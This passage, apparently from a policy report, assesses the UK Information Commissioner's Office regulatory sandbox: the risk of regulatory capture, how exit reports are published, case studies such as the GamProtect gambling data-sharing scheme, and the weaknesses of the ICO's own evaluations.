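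In July 2025 the ICO began to review how it enforces the PECR consent rule, with the aim of allowing new, commercially viable forms of online advertising. It had reached no position by September, but the exit report acknowledges that the work with Meta contributed to its understanding of possible solutions. Meta lost the argument about what the law requires, but it may still have influenced how strictly the ICO will apply it. The ICO also relied mainly on Meta for technical facts, basing its analysis on the company's own account of designs that kept changing. Such reliance is a common route to regulatory capture in complex industries, because officials can come to see a problem as the company does without anyone acting improperly. The ICO reduced this risk by asking publicly for other views.

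### The innovation duty and the enforcement record

The ICO would have to consider innovation even without the sandbox. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, its principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. In doing so, it must "have regard", where relevant, to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, which means it must weigh them properly but need not put them first. It must also consider other matters, including crime prevention and the particular protection that children need.

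The duty makes capture harder to detect. If the ICO decides not to enforce a rule against a promising product, it may be doing what Parliament asked or it may have grown too sympathetic to the company, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. Given the duty, helping companies innovate is also not in itself a sign of capture.

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, attributes the pressure to the government. In a note on online advertising, it described ministers' plans to relax the consent rules for cookies and said the ICO had "followed suit" with its package of growth measures, including the proposed experimentation regime. In November 2025 the group also co-ordinated a letter in which more than 70 academics, lawyers and campaigners asked a parliamentary committee to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO. They wrote after the ICO decided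 not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence's leak of data about Afghans seeking refuge in Britain.

This record is not evidence that the sandbox caused leniency. The Ministry of Defence did not take part in the sandbox, and since 2022 the ICO has had a general policy of fining public bodies less often, which would explain much of the pattern on its own. The sandbox is also far too small to account for the ICO's record across the economy. Someone who thinks the ICO is too weak could still reasonably object to its priorities and want it to spend the sandbox's money on investigations.

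### Has the ICO gone easy on participants?

Helping Heathrow and Onfido did not make the ICO unwilling to act against facial recognition. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance. They had used the technology on more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites without offering them a real alternative. But Serco Leisure had not been through the sandbox, so the case is not evidence of how the ICO treats companies it knows well.

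The Metropolitan Police provides a closer test. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO issued the force with a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026 over privacy failings linked to a platform called Auror. The matter was unrelated to genetic genealogy, but the ICO was willing to take formal public action against an organisation it had admitted to the sandbox two years earlier. A fine would have been stronger evidence, although the general policy on public bodies made one less likely.

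The ICO can also remove participants, but Heathrow left by agreement, so its case does not show whether the ICO would remove a company that wanted to stay.

Evidence of capture would have to show that participants get better treatment than similar organisations for similar conduct. A researcher could compare how the ICO handled complaints and breaches involving participants, before and after they joined, with how it handled those involving comparable outsiders. No such comparison appears to exist, and with so few entrants a modest bias would be hard to detect. Internal documents would be telling if they showed that managers had overruled specialists who thought a product unlawful, or that serious criticisms had been dropped from an exit report after the participant commented on the draft. Another warning sign would be former sandbox staff regularly taking jobs with participants.

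Outsiders can use the review of advertising rules to test whether the ICO is too close to firms. If the ICO decides not to enforce the consent rule against systems like Meta's, it should publish the evidence that they are low-risk and say how much of it came from companies with a stake in the decision. The published cases so far contain generous language and some loose promotion, but no example of the ICO excusing a participant from a rule it enforced against others.

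## What do the exit reports and evaluations show?

Most of what outsiders know about a sandbox project comes from its exit report. The ICO drafts the report before the project ends and invites the participant to comment. Under the ICO's terms, it tries to take those comments into account but alone decides what to include and when to publish. Participants can argue for gentler wording in the draft, but they cannot veto criticism.

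The ICO and sandbox participants can be on warm terms when a project ends. In a letter closing the Betting and Gaming Council's project in July 2023, the ICO (2023) thanked the trade body for its input and said it hoped the Council would agree that the report reflected their "valuable work" together. The ICO also repeated the usual legal limits on its advice.

An exit report summarises the participant's documents and the ICO's advice without reproducing them. A participant that wants the ICO to keep something confidential must mark it in writing and explain why. The ICO then protects the material as it would its own commercially sensitive information, but may use it in anonymised form to write public guidance. Without the ICO's written permission, the participant may share the ICO's feedback only with its own staff, advisers and contractors. A company that thought an exit report had misdescribed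 the advice would therefore need the ICO's consent to publish the original.

### The Smart Data Foundry disclosure

Outsiders can use the Freedom of Information Act to request information beyond the summary in an exit report. Smart Data Foundry, a University of Edinburgh company that supplies financial data to researchers, entered the sandbox to work on a research database and on synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records. In its September 2023 exit report, the ICO described as "vital tools" four documents the company had developed under its guidance: a DPIA, two assessments weighing the company's reasons for using data against people's rights, and a toolkit for judging whether data is anonymous.

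In November 2023 someone asked for copies, and the ICO (2023) released the latest drafts it held, redacting only information about another organisation. It made the redactions under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information whose disclosure another law prohibits. Here that law was section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which bars ICO staff from disclosing non-public information about an identifiable person or business that they obtained through their work, unless they have lawful authority.

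The ICO was fairly open in this case. It admitted in its reply that it held no final versions of the documents and could not say how far the company had changed the drafts. It had publicly praised the documents without keeping, and perhaps without seeing, the versions the company would use. The company had also planned to test its paperwork on a real project, but the ICO dropped this from the plan because they could not find suitable partners in time.

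Section 132 allows disclosure if the business concerned consents. The ICO could therefore ask every participant to agree at the outset to let it publish the participant's final DPIA, with sensitive passages removed.

### Global Cyber Alliance: advice on an abandoned plan

The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit organisation, runs Domain Trust, which collects the names of suspected malicious websites. The service passes them to the companies that register and administer web addresses, which can block a site or take it down. The alliance entered the sandbox in November 2020 mainly to find out whether the ICO could contribute suspicious addresses from its own investigations, and how the law would apply if Domain Trust began collecting details of the people who had registered such addresses.

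On the first question, the ICO advised that a web address is usually not personal data but can be, for instance when it contains someone's name. It then decided that sharing its own data was "not feasible". The exit report discusses the ICO's legal power to share and the format of its records, but doesn't make clear which was the obstacle. On the second question, the ICO suggested legal grounds that the alliance and its partners might use, and warned that details of suspected offenders would need extra safeguards.

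The work finished in October 2021. In December the alliance told the ICO that it had dropped the expansion. No explanation was published. The clearest practical change was a new link to the National Cyber Security Centre on the ICO's own breach reporting form.

The alliance agreed to publication anyway, so that others could use the advice. Both sides deserve credit for this, because a public record of only successful projects would be misleading. The conclusion is odd, however, because the ICO found it "likely" that the alliance had complied with data protection law, but only for the plan to add ICO data, which never went ahead. At most, the finding means that the alliance had prepared properly, and there was no later use of the data to check it against.

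### Cancer Awareness Trust: a better DPIA and no product

The Cancer Awareness Trust asked how it could lawfully build its AI guide to cancer. The guide would search a library of material checked by cancer specialists and pass the relevant documents to a commercial AI model, which would write the answer. People could ask questions without an account or register for more personalised help.

The ICO thought consent would be hard to obtain properly from people without accounts, some of whom would be asking on behalf of a relative. It thought a better fit seemed to be "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires an organisation to balance its purposes against people's rights. Health data would also need a second legal condition. The ICO warned the trust not to assume that users without accounts were anonymous, since what they typed, combined with technical data such as an IP address,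 could identify them.

The trust submitted two versions of its data protection impact assessment. The second described the flow of data more clearly and had stronger measures to limit what the service collected. The ICO still wanted more work on data sharing, anonymisation and how the trust would keep its medical library up to date. The trust decided to begin with particular cancers based on its own research and user testing, so not every change during the project resulted from the sandbox.

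The report's lessons are based on a design rather than a working service. It contains no measurements of how often the AI gave wrong answers or whether the proposed filters removed personal details. In August 2025, Digital Health's *Cancer Awareness Trust to pilot support platform in the UK* (2025) reported plans for a pilot with prostate and breast cancer communities, but there is no public record of results. In June 2026, the ICO still said on its project web page that the platform "will enable everyone to navigate cancer", and did not mention the trust's liquidation.

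### Gambling: from a concept to 12,778 people

The Single Customer View is the best-documented case of a sandbox idea reaching the public. People with a gambling problem often hold accounts with several companies, so each company sees only part of their gambling. In July 2020, a House of Lords committee recommended that the ICO help remove the "perceived" data protection barriers to sharing information about these customers. The ICO had already told the committee that the law should not be considered a barrier, so the sandbox's task was to work out the details.

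The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, entered the sandbox in November 2020 with a model in which companies would send data about customers' behaviour to a central system, which would calculate a risk score and share it with the other companies. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021) concluded that such sharing "may be lawful" on either of two grounds, legitimate interests or a task in the public interest. It added that some of the data would probably count as health data, which has special protection. The project left out data on whether customers could afford their losses, because companies checked this in different ways. The ICO also revised its advice after a further internal legal review, so even a participant in close contact with the ICO could not treat its initial advice as final.

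The Betting and Gaming Council's project, which began in February 2022, was much narrower. If a customer told one company about a serious gambling problem, it would close the account and send the other companies the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. They would then close any matching accounts. The council argued that this was not health data, because customers could be included for other reasons. The ICO disagreed and told the companies to treat all of it as specially protected. It said legitimate interests was "likely to be appropriate" as the legal ground.

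During the project, the companies cut the list of statements that would trigger sharing from seven to five, removing those about debt and about harm to work, studies or family life. This reduced the number of people whose details they would share, but also the number they might help. The exit report does not say whether the ICO asked for the cut.

The ICO ended the project in November 2022, before any test with real customers. It thought the companies still had work to do on the risks it had identified but no longer needed the sandbox, and it wanted its staff for other work. Its final feedback at the time said the data retention policy did not justify the periods chosen. It had also told the companies that their privacy notice needed changes to comply with the law. The companies later said they had dealt with the risks, but the ICO did not check this or review two later changes. The companies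 extended account closures from two years to five, and they may now share a customer's reason for closure if the company that closed the account leaves the scheme.

By then the scheme was called GamProtect. Its trial began in February 2023 with four of the largest gambling businesses, according to SBC News (2023), five months before the public could read the ICO's concerns. Its later growth is unusually easy to follow:

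- By September 2024 it had identified 5,527 people, according to Miller (2024), in *GamProtect Launch Event*, a speech by a Gambling Commission director. At least one company had found a match for 88% of them, and at least two for 66%.
- By May 2025 seven operators had joined, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025).
- By 20 March 2026 it had 12,778 people registered, according to the Gambling Commission's *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request.

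The match rates suggest the scheme addresses a real problem, since most people who disclosed serious harm to one company apparently had an account elsewhere. It is much harder to tell whether the scheme reduces harm. The Gambling Commission holds no figures on blocked attempts to gamble, and it would neither confirm nor deny whether it has records of registered people who gambled anyway. People blocked by the participating companies could also gamble with a company outside the scheme.

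The sandbox probably deserves some credit for the scheme. Miller said a sound legal basis was fundamental to the project, and the ICO settled a disagreement about health data that might otherwise have surfaced after launch. But Miller also told companies that the legal basis "has been secured with the ICO", which is a stronger claim than anything the ICO wrote. The ICO had been discussing the subject with the Gambling Commission since 2019, so ordinary advice might have produced a similar scheme.

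### What participants told the ICO

The ICO has published two reviews of the sandbox, in 2021 and 2024, and wrote both itself. The table shows what participants told the ICO at each stage.

| Review | When the ICO asked | Respondents | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | After application | Not stated | Staff helpful, form too vague |
| 2021 | After agreeing the plan | Not stated | Largely pleased; one wanted key policy questions identified earlier |
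| 2021 | Before exit | Not stated | Three favourable themes, no scores |
| 2021 | Overall | Not stated | 90% satisfaction |
| 2024 | During application | 14 | Average score of 9.1 out of 10 |
| 2024 | While planning | 13 | Average score of 9.7 out of 10 |
| 2024 | After the project | 8 | All understood compliance better and felt more confident |

The ICO described the exit feedback in the 2021 review as "quantitative" but published no numbers from it. The 90% satisfaction figure is also hard to interpret, because the trial had only ten participants and the ICO does not say how many answered or how it defined satisfaction.

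The high scores in the 2024 review came only from organisations admitted to the sandbox, which gave them before the main work had begun. The scores show that staff answered questions quickly and understood the products, which matters to a small company, but they cannot show that the advice was good. The most useful criticism in either review came from the 2019 applicants, who included some the ICO had turned down. Their complaints led the ICO to redesign the application process.

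The exit survey is more relevant, but only eight of the 14 participants completed it. The ICO had introduced it recently, so some of the other six may have left too early to take part. But satisfied participants may also have been more likely to respond, and people who have just received months of free help are likely to rate it generously. Participants who feel more confident about compliance may also still fail to comply.

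### Savings and wider effects

Nearly all of the eight respondents reported significant savings, though the ICO gives amounts for only four. Those four estimates add up to between £240,000 and about £1.1 million. The total roughly indicates what participants would otherwise have spent on lawyers, consultants and their own time. It leaves out the cost of the ICO's staff, so it is not a net benefit to the country. It may also understate how much the sandbox helped start-ups that could never have afforded a lawyer, since they may have saved little money.

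The ICO has also put the value of its work for businesses at about £233 million over five years. This estimate covers its work for businesses generally, including guidance and advice that any company can use, and does not isolate the sandbox's contribution, so it is not a measure of the sandbox's return. The top of the range for the four participants is less than 0.5% of that figure, but the two numbers measure different things, so the percentage only gives a sense of scale.

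The government's evaluation of its Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which gives regulators grants to support innovation, has a similar limitation. In 2018 the fund gave the ICO a grant for its innovation hub, a service separate from the sandbox, so a good result for the fund would not show that the sandbox works.

Both reviews also list wider effects. In 2021 the ICO said the sandbox had "assisted with" projects including a registry for COVID-19 vaccine trials, but did not explain what would have gone differently without it. The same review reports that Novartis, which had joined to explore voice technology in healthcare, offered its product to the NHS without the voice function because the company's priorities changed during the pandemic. A reader could easily credit the sandbox with this apparent privacy improvement.

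Some claims in the 2024 review are more specific. Thames Valley Police was combining data from several public bodies to study the causes of serious violence. The ICO pointed out the risk of matching records to the wrong person and helped the force reduce the amount of personal data it would use, though the ICO does not say by how much. The ICO also worked with the Home Office on the data protection passages of the national guidance on serious violence. Changes to guidance, like the one that followed the Yoti project, are probably the best evidence of public benefit, because anyone can read them and organisations outside the sandbox can use them. The review is less convincing when it counts the ICO's reputation as a "forward thinking regulator" among the benefits.

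### What a proper evaluation would need

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Organisations that apply to a data protection regulator for help probably care more about compliance than most, and the ICO then chooses the most promising, so participants might have done well without the sandbox. In 2019 the ICO turned away more than 50 applicants. It could have asked them a year later whether they had launched their products, what they had spent on legal advice and how their designs had changed. The sample would have been too small for firm statistics, but large differences would have been informative.

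The ICO also does little follow-up. Its involvement usually ends while a product is still a plan or a pilot, and information about GamProtect's later use comes from the gambling regulator and the trade press. Neither review reports the views of the people whose data sandbox participants used. A gambler whose accounts were closed after one conversation could say whether the email explained why and whether the closure helped. Such answers would test the claim of public benefit more directly than a trade body's score.

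Norway's data protection authority had outside consultants evaluate its sandbox, which the ICO says its own scheme helped inspire. Outside evaluation separates the people who judge a sandbox from those who run it, and participants may speak more freely to someone who does not regulate them. It does not solve the problem of comparison, because the evaluator still has only the same handful of self-selected participants to study.

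In its 2025 paper, CIPL called for measurable success criteria. The ICO could easily add these to each sandbox plan. For the gambling project, the criteria might have included a retention policy that addressed the ICO's objections before launch, a limit on wrongly matched customers, and a count of registered people who still opened accounts. The ICO could have checked all three a year after the project ended.
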